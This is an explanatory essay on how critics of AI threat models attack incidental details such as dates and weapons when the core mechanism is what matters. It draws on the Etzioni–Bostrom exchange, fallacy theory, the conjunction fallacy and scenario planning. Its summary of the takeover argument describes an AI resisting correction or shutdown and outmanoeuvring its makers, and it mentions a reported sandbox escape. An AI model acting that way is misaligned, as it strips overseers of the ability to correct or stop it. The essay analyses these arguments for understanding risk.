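# Refuting AI threat models by attacking incidental details rather than core mechanisms

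## What a threat model claims, and what it means to attack a detail

An AI threat model is an account of how AI could lead to harm, including who or what causes the harm, by what steps, and under which conditions. People who warn of such harms usually illustrate the threat model with a specific scenario that includes names, dates and methods. Critics often argue that the weapon in the scenario would not work, or that the date is far too early, and conclude that the warning is unfounded. Whether that conclusion is fair or a mistake in reasoning depends on how much of the argument rested on the detail they attacked.

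A short exchange from 2016 is a good first example because the detail in dispute was only a date. Two years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, which he defined as an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that such a system could do unlimited harm and that people should start work on the problem long before anyone builds one. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to the news coverage that followed, so he surveyed experts. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by AI Impacts, the AAAI, a learned society for AI researchers, sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years,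 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline to the effect that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by adding the last two groups together, which gave 92 percent. BioEdge's summary, *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, describes this 92 percent as thinking superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

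Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. Bostrom had also written that the experts in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates, and Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni's reasoning would therefore imply that neither man considered superintelligence a threat, although both had argued in print that it was. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited researchers in the field about them, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or worse.

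### What the argument contains besides a date

If the date is not part of Bostrom's argument, we need to identify what is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual line of reasoning in five steps, which also introduce the subject's basic vocabulary.

The first step is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Such a mistake results in misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers intended. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goal without improving the goal, so even a very intelligent system can't be counted on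 to work out what its makers meant and do that instead.

The second step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess have little in common, but each will fail at its task if somebody unplugs it. (People dispute how far this holds for real systems, especially when they discuss the paperclip maximiser.) The third step is a rapid rise in ability. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and that this cycle would repeat. Writers call the rise a fast takeoff when AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in only days to months. In the fourth step, people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct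 it or shut it down, and it resists because being corrected or shut down would keep it from its goal. In the fifth, the system foresees and defeats their attempts because it is now far more capable than its makers.

A threat model can be stated without names, dates or a specific weapon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, has argued for decades that superintelligence would be deadly. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which introduces the group's views, rests the case for danger on four claims: AI progress has no ceiling at the human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; and building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Bensinger and colleagues would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. But a reader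 who rejects everything they say about timing would still have to address their conclusion that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

Causal claims like these make up a threat model's core mechanism. They must hold for the harm to follow, whichever story one tells. A route is one of several concrete ways the same mechanism could produce the harm. An incidental detail is a feature of the scenario that one can replace or drop while the conclusion still follows. A premise or detail is load-bearing if the conclusion does not follow without it.

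Two threat models may also share only their outcome. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two pathways to extinction. In one, an AI pursues aims of its own. In the other, people use AI as a tool and cause the harm, by accident or on purpose. Their example of the second is a system that chemists designed to find medicines and that researchers then easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Proving that no machine will ever have aims of its own would refute the first threat model but not the second.

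### Denying the antecedent

Put baldly, the reasoning of a critic who stops at the story runs like this:

- If this story happens, disaster follows.
- The story will not happen.
- Therefore there will be no disaster.

Logicians call this denying the antecedent, the antecedent being the "if" part of the first line. In symbols, the argument is S → D, not-S, therefore not-D. It is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, if the pipe under the sink bursts, the kitchen will flood. But the kitchen may flood even if the pipe doesn't burst, because the washing machine can leak.

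A critic can repair this argument by adding either of two premises. The first is that the story is the only route to the disaster (D → S), in which case not-S does imply not-D. That is a strong claim to make about any story with names and dates in it, and people who write such stories seldom make it. The second is that every route shares the flaw that rules out this one. Suppose every route requires F, so that D → F. If F is false, the disaster won't happen by any route, including those nobody has thought of, and a critic who can show this doesn't need to discuss any story.

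Etzioni connected his evidence to his conclusion with a different kind of premise. The survey showed, at most, that superintelligence was probably more than 25 years off. To conclude that it is no threat, one has to add that a danger more than 25 years off is no threat, and Etzioni added this with his phrase about the foreseeable horizon. The premise makes the argument valid, but it is hard to believe. Dafoe and Russell attacked it directly, arguing that anyone who accepts it must also stop worrying about climate change.

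A critic can more modestly argue, without committing a fallacy, that the author has given no good reason to expect disaster. If the story was the author's only support, refuting it leaves the conclusion unsupported but not disproved, and it is up to the author to find a better argument. Saying that the story is implausible is also different from saying that it will not happen. How far one implausible story should change an estimate of the total risk is a question of probability, which the next section covers.

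Many sceptics have taken the second repair and attacked something that every route needs. Etzioni did so two years before the survey, in an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Etzioni objected that the popular picture of dangerous AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting an AI to start acting for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. If this is right, the second and fourth steps of the argument fail whatever date is chosen. Dafoe and Russell have an answer of sorts. They locate the danger in deploying a powerful optimiser whose human makers gave it a slightly wrong objective, which doesn't require the AI to develop purposes of its own. Their answer, like Etzioni's objection, is about the mechanism.

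Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She is rejecting the orthogonality thesis, or at least the way people use it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and classes it with electricity and the internet. Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the leading companies cannot build superintelligence, that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce it. These critics may all be mistaken, and what the companies build next could disprove Newport's claim in particular. But a defender cannot answer any of them by changing the details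 of the scenario.

Twenty respondents to Etzioni's survey, a quarter of the total, also denied a premise that Bostrom's argument depends on by answering that superintelligence would "never" arrive. Both sides passed over them rather quickly. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline overstates the data in the other direction, since "inevitable" was not among the options, and it gives little attention to the twenty. If Etzioni had written the article about them and asked for their reasons, it would have been shorter and a stronger challenge to Bostrom.

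Listing the premises first makes this sort of criticism easier to do and to judge. The sceptical talk *Superintelligence*, given in Zagreb in October 2016 and published that year on the website Idle Words, lists the premises Bostrom's argument needs before raising any objections. The list starts with the uncontroversial premise that thinking minds exist. The audience could then see which premise each objection was meant to refute.

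### Straw men, weak men and iron men

An attack on a threat model's scenario is a straw man, in the standard sense, only if it misrepresents the position it attacks. Defenders of a threat model tend to call every such attack a straw man, which is usually inexact. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) gives the standard definition, in which an arguer misrepresents somebody's position to make it easier to object to, criticises the weaker version, and then acts as though the real position had been refuted. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) likewise identifies two elements, a refutation and a misrepresentation.

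Etzioni gave a fair example of this in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full. Etzioni wrote that Bostrom's book and *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that "malevolent superintelligence" is a risk to humanity's existence. Malevolence is easy to mock, but Dafoe and Russell had already explained, in reply to Etzioni, that the risk doesn't depend on it. A system can do damage by pursuing a badly written objective without wishing anyone harm.

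Most attacks on scenarios, by contrast, report the scenario correctly. For these cases, *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) offers a useful idea, the selection form of the straw man, which it distinguishes from the familiar representation form. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) summarises the difference: a critic using the representation form misstates the strength of a particular argument, while a critic using the selection form misstates the strength of the opposition as a whole, or the state of the debate, by choosing a weak opponent to answer.

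Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call the selection form the weak man and apply it to arguments as well as opponents. The critic takes the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws a larger conclusion about the opponent's case. In their example, somebody defends local food on the independent grounds that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, does not travel across the country, and keeps local farms going. The critic shows that the fuel savings in transport are tiny and declares the whole movement ludicrous. The point about fuel may be sound, but it leaves the other grounds unanswered. Aikin and Casey add a third kind, the hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly view and attributes it to nobody in particular, often with the words "some say".

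An attack on an author's own scenario is therefore usually a weak man. The author can't truthfully object "I never said that", because the critic can quote the story accurately. But an accurate quotation can still be unfair, because readers assume that a critic who answers one part of a book has picked the part that matters, and they conclude that the rest has been refuted too. The attack becomes a straw man if the critic presents the author's illustration as a forecast. It is not a fallacy if the story was the author's whole case or the best part of it.

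Etzioni's 2016 article both challenges a detail of Bostrom's book and misstates the book's argument. Bostrom did report surveys of expert opinion on timing, so the article was challenging something in the book, though a minor part of it. But by suggesting that the warning depended on those surveys, it attributed to Bostrom a view he had disowned in print. Bostrom rejects a related misreading just as firmly in the book's first chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, where he tells readers that the book is not about "technological acceleration" or "the singularity".

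Choosing a weak target is often harmless. A music teacher who tells a pupil that the playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to make a point about intonation, and clearing away the silliest argument first may improve the discussion that follows. Aikin and Casey consider these moves fallacious when the arguer uses them to close a discussion too early or to portray the opponent as unworthy of a hearing. Etzioni's article originally did some of both. Its headline presented the question as settled, and its text quoted an anonymous respondent who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for the quotation, both privately and in print, and reopened the discussion by saying that time would tell on their remaining differences.

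Stevens makes two observations that matter for popular writing about AI. A straw man can come from honest misunderstanding, and the person whose argument it distorts can fall for it too. People who worked through an argument years ago often remember the conclusion but forget the steps, so they may accept both a distorted version of their own reasons and the refutation of that version. Someone who once followed all five steps above but now remembers only a striking story may give up the view even though the original reasons for it were never discussed.

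Defenders have a corresponding vice, which Aikin and Casey call the iron man. A third party improves a speaker's bad argument and then presents the improved version as what the speaker had said all along. In their example, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer had the facts right, but a blogger defended Cantor on the ground that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. This was a much better claim than the one Cantor had made. By substituting it, the blogger misrepresented the interviewer's position, because a sound criticism of what Cantor said now appeared mistaken. In a later paper, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), Aikin and Casey treat the difference between proper and improper strengthening as a limit on the virtue of open-mindedness.

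When somebody refutes an AI scenario, a defender may likewise reply that the detail never mattered and offer a general argument instead. If the scenario's author had already made that argument, the defender is correcting the record. Otherwise, the defender is iron-manning and should admit to the critic that the original argument failed. Dafoe and Russell were correcting the record, because the sentence they relied on was Bostrom's own and predated Etzioni's article.

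### The replacement test

The replacement test checks whether an attacked detail is incidental or essential to the conclusion. One replaces the detail with a plausible alternative and checks whether the conclusion still follows. In practice, this takes five steps.

1. Write down the conclusion the author draws, including how bad the outcome is, how likely, and how soon.
2. Grant the critic's point, and assume that the attacked detail is false.
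3. Put a plausible alternative in its place, one that the same objection does not also defeat.
4. Ask whether the conclusion still follows, and as strongly as before. If it does, the detail was incidental; if it does not, the detail was load-bearing.
5. Look at what the author wrote before the attack. If the author leaned on the detail then and calls it incidental only now, the critic has refuted the original argument, and the repaired one is new.

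The third step keeps the test honest. A defender who swaps one method for another that needs the same impossible technology has replaced nothing.

We can apply this to Etzioni. If we take Bostrom's conclusion to be that a superintelligence could do irreversible harm and that nobody yet knows how to control one, it doesn't depend on the date. Even if superintelligence will not arrive within 25 years, and we replace twenty years with sixty, the conclusion follows as well as before, as Bostrom had said in advance. The survey therefore doesn't weaken his argument.

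The result depends on the conclusion, though, and this exchange involved at least three. Etzioni was complaining about news coverage, and many newspaper readers had concluded that they should be afraid of something about to happen. That conclusion depends on the date, so a survey in which nobody expects superintelligence within ten years is a good reply to it. The survey refuted those readers' conclusion, but not Bostrom, whom Etzioni had named. Etzioni and his critics agreed afterwards that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied.

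The third conclusion, which Dafoe and Russell count as part of the book's message, is that people should start work on the problem now. The date when superintelligence arrives affects this conclusion but doesn't settle it. One of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence to take "centuries most likely", and if everyone knew that to be true, the case for starting this year would be much weaker. But nobody knows the date, so the case depends instead on how two lengths of time compare. Call the time the safety work needs L, and the time between the first reliable warning sign and the arrival of the dangerous system W. Waiting for the sign is safe only if W is at least as long as L.

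Etzioni's 2020 article is about this. It lists warning signs, or "canaries": AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a program that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Etzioni wrote that when one appears, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do, which means W exceeds L in the notation above. *Response to Oren Etzioni* agrees with much of the list but objects to the timing. It argues that several of these feats would come only when human-level AI was already close, so W might be short, while the safety work might take many years. Chatbots have held substantive conversations for some time now, so at least one warning sign has appeared, but how much time that leaves is still in dispute. Both sides in this later exchange want to know when to begin the safety work, and timing is essential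 to that question, so neither is attacking an incidental detail.

The speed of the rise presents a similar difficulty. If a fast takeoff is replaced with thirty years of steady improvement, the fifth step still holds, because a superintelligence that develops slowly is just as capable in the end. The fourth step becomes less convincing, since people would have decades to find and correct their mistakes on weaker systems. The argument still supports its conclusion, but less strongly, so whether it needs a fast takeoff depends on how confident a conclusion the author wanted.

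The two sides have to agree on what they are arguing about before running the test, and often they have not. Ten years after the survey, Etzioni debated Tegmark on video. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, reports that they disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error explained an incident that summer in which an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that developers use for tests. But they agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Those recommendations hold under either explanation, while the claim that AI systems have begun to act on aims of their own depends heavily on which explanation is right.

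## How much one refuted scenario should change a risk estimate

Adding a detail to a story about the future can lower the story's probability but never raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule of probability, by which the chance that A and B both happen can't exceed the chance that B happens, or P(A & B) ≤ P(B). A dock strike in March is no more likely than a dock strike at some point in the year, because every March strike is also a strike that year. The rule holds whether or not A causes B, and applying it doesn't require knowing the actual probabilities.

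People often judge a more detailed description to be more probable than a less detailed one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was outspoken and very bright, had majored in philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second description, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

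Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling out the possibility that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When 119 other students rated both statements on a nine-point scale, 82 percent rated the longer one higher. When Tversky and Kahneman spelled out that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57 percent still made the mistake. They also asked students which statement they would bet on to win ten dollars, and 56 percent picked the longer one, which can never win when the shorter one loses. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36 percent of them still made the mistake.

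Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well a description fits instead of counting the cases it covers. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it improves the fit. In a story about the future, a believable cause can have the same effect. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half the students considered a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few very high answers) was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake with the flood.

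Professionals did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47 percent chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break, more than three times as high.

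The forecasters have a partial defence. Those who read about Poland had learned of a possible cause that the others may not have considered, which is a reasonable basis for raising an estimate. The mistake would then lie with the group who saw only the diplomatic break and did not think hard enough about what might cause it. This is probably true of some of them. A scenario can legitimately raise a reader's estimate of an outcome by pointing to a route the reader had overlooked, but the whole scenario still can't be more likely than the outcome alone.

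### Too much fear, then too much reassurance

In the blog post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, applied these results to futurists and invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. The same test applies to people who warn about AI. Many details in a scenario such as AI 2027, which gives a dated account of how superintelligence arrives, are bound to be wrong, and readers who find it gripping are likely to overestimate its probability.

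The same habit can mislead a reader when a critic refutes the story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by means of scenarios favours an outcome that comes about through one chain of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. For example, it is easier to picture an outdoor wedding going as arranged than to picture all the things that might spoil it. If a harm has many routes, a reader who has followed one of them closely has probably given the others little thought, so once a critic rules out that route, none seems to be left.

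An unconvincing story can even make people surer that nothing unusual will happen. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* mentions a finding by decision researcher Paul Schoemaker on confidence ranges, the ranges within which people feel fairly sure that an unknown figure lies. Schoemaker found that asking people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes can narrow these ranges instead of widening them, because people don't believe the reasons they come up with. They treat their failure to think of a good story as evidence that there isn't one. The experiment didn't involve judgments about AI, so it only suggests how readers might react to a refuted AI scenario.

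People make the error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell in each group, only 25 percent did so, and this dropped to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of an AI scenario can use the same method by imagining 100 futures and estimating in how many the harm occurs by any route, and in how many it occurs by the route in the story.

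### A model with five routes

A small model makes the difference between those two numbers concrete. Suppose that the core mechanism of some threat model holds with probability 0.2, and that if it holds there are five routes to the harm. Each route works with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and any one of them is enough. A route "works" here if it would produce the harm given that the mechanism holds. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, so the total risk is

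0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 16.6 percent.

These figures are invented and estimate no real danger. They only show how the arithmetic behaves.

Now suppose a critic proves that one of the five routes can't work, perhaps because the weapon it relies on is physically impossible. Four routes remain, and the risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or 15.2 percent, which is less than a tenth lower than before. Suppose another critic instead gives good reasons to think the mechanism is only half as likely, which lowers its probability to 0.1. The risk then falls to 8.3 percent, even though each of the five routes is still as likely to succeed if the mechanism is real.

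A critic who only calls the story improbable has achieved even less. Suppose the story uses one of the five routes and also names a year, which has a one in ten chance of being right, and a company, which has a one in four chance. If these are independent of everything else, the chance of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.15 percent, which is about a hundredth of the total risk. A careful author would agree that the story is very unlikely to come true as written and would not have to lower the estimate of the risk.

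So far the model's results support the warning, but they depend on assumptions that a sceptic may reasonably reject. One is the number of routes. With two routes instead of five, the risk starts at 10.2 percent, and closing one lowers it to 6 percent. With a single route, closing it removes the risk altogether. A defender who answers every refutation by saying that there are plenty of other routes needs some reason to think so.

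Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because routes written by the same author often need the same thing. All five might require an AI to run for months on stolen computers without anybody noticing. Suppose this shared premise holds with probability 0.5, and each route works with probability 0.6 if the premise holds and never otherwise. Each route still works with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before. But the total risk falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or 9.9 percent, because when one route fails, the others are now more likely to fail too.

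Suppose we learn that one of these linked routes fails, and we learn nothing about why. If the shared premise holds, a route fails with probability 0.4, and if the premise is false, the route is certain to fail. The failure is therefore evidence against the premise. By Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, the premise now has probability

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.286.

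The four remaining routes all depend on that weakened premise, so the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.286 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 5.6 percent. One refutation has removed more than two-fifths of the risk. If a second route fails in the same unexplained way, the risk drops to 2.6 percent, compared with 13.1 percent after two refutations in the version with independent routes. Sceptics who trust the next AI scenario less after seeing several refuted may be reasoning correctly.

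Usually a critic does give a reason, and how far the estimate should move depends on that reason. If the route fails because of a flaw peculiar to it, such as a chemical that breaks down in sunlight, the shared premise keeps its probability of 0.5 and the risk falls only from 9.9 to 9.7 percent. If the critic shows that nobody could run an AI on stolen computers for months unnoticed, all five routes fail and the risk is zero. This is why the replacement test requires an alternative that the same objection does not defeat.

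How much a refutation should lower the risk estimate also depends on why the author chose the story, because routes are seldom equally good. Suppose again that the routes are independent, but that the one in the story works with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.1 each. The risk is 14.8 percent with all five open and 6.9 percent with the best one closed. An author who searched hard for the most convincing route and published it has also revealed that the others looked weaker. If the published route then fails for a reason the author should have seen, readers have grounds to doubt the author's judgement of the rest. An author who picked a story because it was short and easy to follow has revealed much less about the other routes. As in the replacement test, what the author wrote before the attack is the best guide to why the story was chosen.

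In all these cases the critic shows that a route would fail for physical or engineering reasons even if the mechanism held, which doesn't change the probability of the mechanism. An observation can lower that probability. If an AI had a clear opportunity to take the first of the five independent routes and no harm followed, then either the route doesn't work, or the mechanism doesn't hold and the AI had no reason to try it. The observation makes both explanations more likely, so the probability of the mechanism drops from 0.2 to 0.149 and the remaining risk to 11.3 percent, compared with 15.2 percent after the purely technical refutation.

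### Routes and steps

The routes in the model are alternatives, but the mechanism usually consists of several claims that must all be true. MIRI's case for danger rests on four such claims. A reader who gives each one a probability of 2/3, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with (2/3)⁴, or just under 0.2, for all four. Refuting any one of them reduces the product to zero. Sceptics can therefore legitimately use the conjunction rule to argue against a mechanism with many steps, provided each step really is necessary and they don't treat correlated claims as independent.

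Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used this argument in 1972, against a comfortable forecast instead of an alarming one. Many managers expected oil supplies to keep growing with demand. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that the planners wrote out what would have to happen for those managers to be right, and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. The industry would have to find enormous new reserves, the producing countries would have to pump oil as fast as consumers wanted it, and there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because no spare capacity would be left to handle them.

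In estimating the first miracle, the exploration staff happened to use the same figure as the model above, giving each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves the forecast required from it. The forecast would hold only if every province succeeded. If the five provinces were independent, the chance of that would be 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of one percent. With five independent routes that each have a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. How much refuting one detail should lower a risk estimate depends on whether the detail is one of several requirements or one of several alternative routes.

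### What scenario planners intend

Pierre Wack, who led this work, did not intend the scenarios as predictions. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell had brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives with plausible stories about the business world around the company. In his own account, Wack describes the scenarios as less concerned with outcomes than with "understanding the forces that would eventually compel an outcome".

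For oil, those forces were the interests of the producing countries. The planners compared each country's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue usefully, and found none with plenty of both. Countries such as Saudi Arabia, which had vast reserves but few uses for more money, would do better to leave oil in the ground than to sell it and see inflation erode the proceeds. The planners expected these countries to hold back production eventually, making the price jump. The scenarios put the jump in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. It came in the autumn of 1973, triggered by the Arab-Israeli war and the oil embargo. Someone in 1972 could have made a good case that the 1975 talks would pass quietly and still have been wrong about the price of oil.

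In 1973, Shell's planners also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the same disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared for it too early. This applies the replacement test to a decision instead of an argument. The planners also identified what could delay the disruption, so critics knew what they had to argue to refute the scenarios and not just their timing. Either somebody would have to discover reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in a country that could use all the revenue, or the consuming countries would have to seize control of the producers.

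Wack is describing his own success more than ten years later, so hindsight may colour his account. By that account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios, which involved senior leaders more, had a far deeper effect, though they were perhaps less brilliant. The aim of scenario planning has stayed much the same. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, say that planners typically develop a small set of contrasting, plausible scenarios without trying to predict which will occur.

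Stories about the future can help people even though they badly misjudge how likely those stories are. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, ran experiments on this and concluded that scenario planning seems to work by using one bias against another. Managers tend to be overconfident that the future will resemble the present. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a vivid story about a different future looks more probable to them than it is, which pulls them away from their fixed expectation, so the two errors partly cancel. The benefit depends on the reader starting with that overconfidence, so someone who is already very worried about AI does not need a story that makes disaster look likelier.

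How people's judgment changes also depends on which scenario they read. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments in which using several scenarios did not make experts more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they were considering. Somebody who reads a single disaster scenario is influenced in only one direction, which planners try to prevent by writing several contrasting scenarios.

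### Plausible or probable

Planners in Shell's tradition generally refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios, because doing so properly would require a complete list of what might happen, and they doubt that anyone can write one for the distant future. They ask instead whether a scenario is plausible. Other planners do assign probabilities, and the two camps have argued about it for decades. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, consider it unproductive to insist on one or the other and propose various ways to combine plausibility and probability.

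Anyone who defends an AI scenario by saying it was only meant to be plausible, not probable, is relying on a distinction that readers may not notice. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this during the coronavirus pandemic. Participants did part of a planning exercise about either further waves of the virus in the United Kingdom or the British housing market. They were asked for high and low values that were extreme but still "probable", extreme but still "plausible", or "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and only "surprising" drew more extreme ones. A critic who treats a plausible scenario as a forecast is therefore reading it much as ordinary people do. The author's disclaimer still matters for judging what the author argued, but it can't be relied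 on to control what readers come to believe.

Some researchers on energy and climate policy go further and consider detailed storylines a bad tool for thinking about uncertainty. They point out that past long-range projections of energy use and emissions were overconfident, and that storylines without probabilities are likely to make this worse. Each added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. A planner who studies four detailed storylines may conclude that the real future must lie somewhere among them.

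This is a serious objection to using an AI scenario as evidence of how likely a disaster is. But it doesn't help someone who has just refuted one, because the refutation feels more complete than it is when other routes are hard to imagine. Other climate scientists defend storylines for a different purpose. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) argue in *Storylines* that exploring the boundaries of what is plausible guards against false precision and surprise. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody infers a probability from the story. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge how probable it is.

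### Movie-plot threats

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005) argued that governments can waste money when they confuse a threat with one story about it. He complained that American officials were defending the country against specific plots that might have come from an action film. Officials banned small pointed objects from aircraft after the hijackers of September 11, 2001 used small blades, and they made passengers take off their shoes after Richard Reid tried to hide a bomb in his. Such measures work "only if we guess right". If a government spends billions on protecting the subway and the terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money.

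Schneier mocked the habit the following year with a competition for the "most unlikely, yet still plausible" attack, and Boing Boing's *Terrorist movie plot contest* (2006) reproduced the rules. He also opposed inviting science fiction writers to dream up terrorist attacks, arguing in a column quoted by Boing Boing (2009) that more imagination produces more movie-plot threats, and with them more fear and an exaggerated idea of the risk. He attributed the success of the 2001 attacks to poor coordination and control within the FBI and some luck on the attackers' side, not to a failure of imagination.

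Schneier still took terrorism seriously. He wanted the money spent on intelligence work, which can stop terrorists whatever they are planning, and on emergency response, which limits the damage from any attack. A critic who disproves one AI scenario and declares the danger over makes the same mistake as an official who secures the subway but not the buses. So does a campaigner who wants a law against only the weapon in that scenario.

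Schneier's argument also exposes a weakness in the model of five routes. The model assumes that closing one route doesn't change the risk from the others, but attackers who find the subway guarded can go elsewhere. Suppose they can make only one attempt and the five routes look equally good to them. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. If the attackers see a defender close one route, the risk is still 6 percent, because they choose another. The same would hold for an AI that pursued a harmful goal and could compare its options.

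In 2005, though, nobody doubted that terrorists existed and wanted to kill people, so Schneier could take the mechanism for granted and argue only about the routes an attack might take. Many AI sceptics deny that a system would ever pursue such a goal, and an analogy with terrorists, who certainly do, gives them no reason to change their minds.

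## The paperclip maximiser and the coffee-fetching robot

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into factories for them. It is probably the best-known illustration of AI risk, but it takes up only a few sentences of the paper that made it known, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom listed ways in which a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions, one of which was that it need not have humanlike motives, and he gave two examples. A superintelligence might have no goal except to serve humanity, and no desire to rebel. It might also have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Both examples illustrate the orthogonality thesis.

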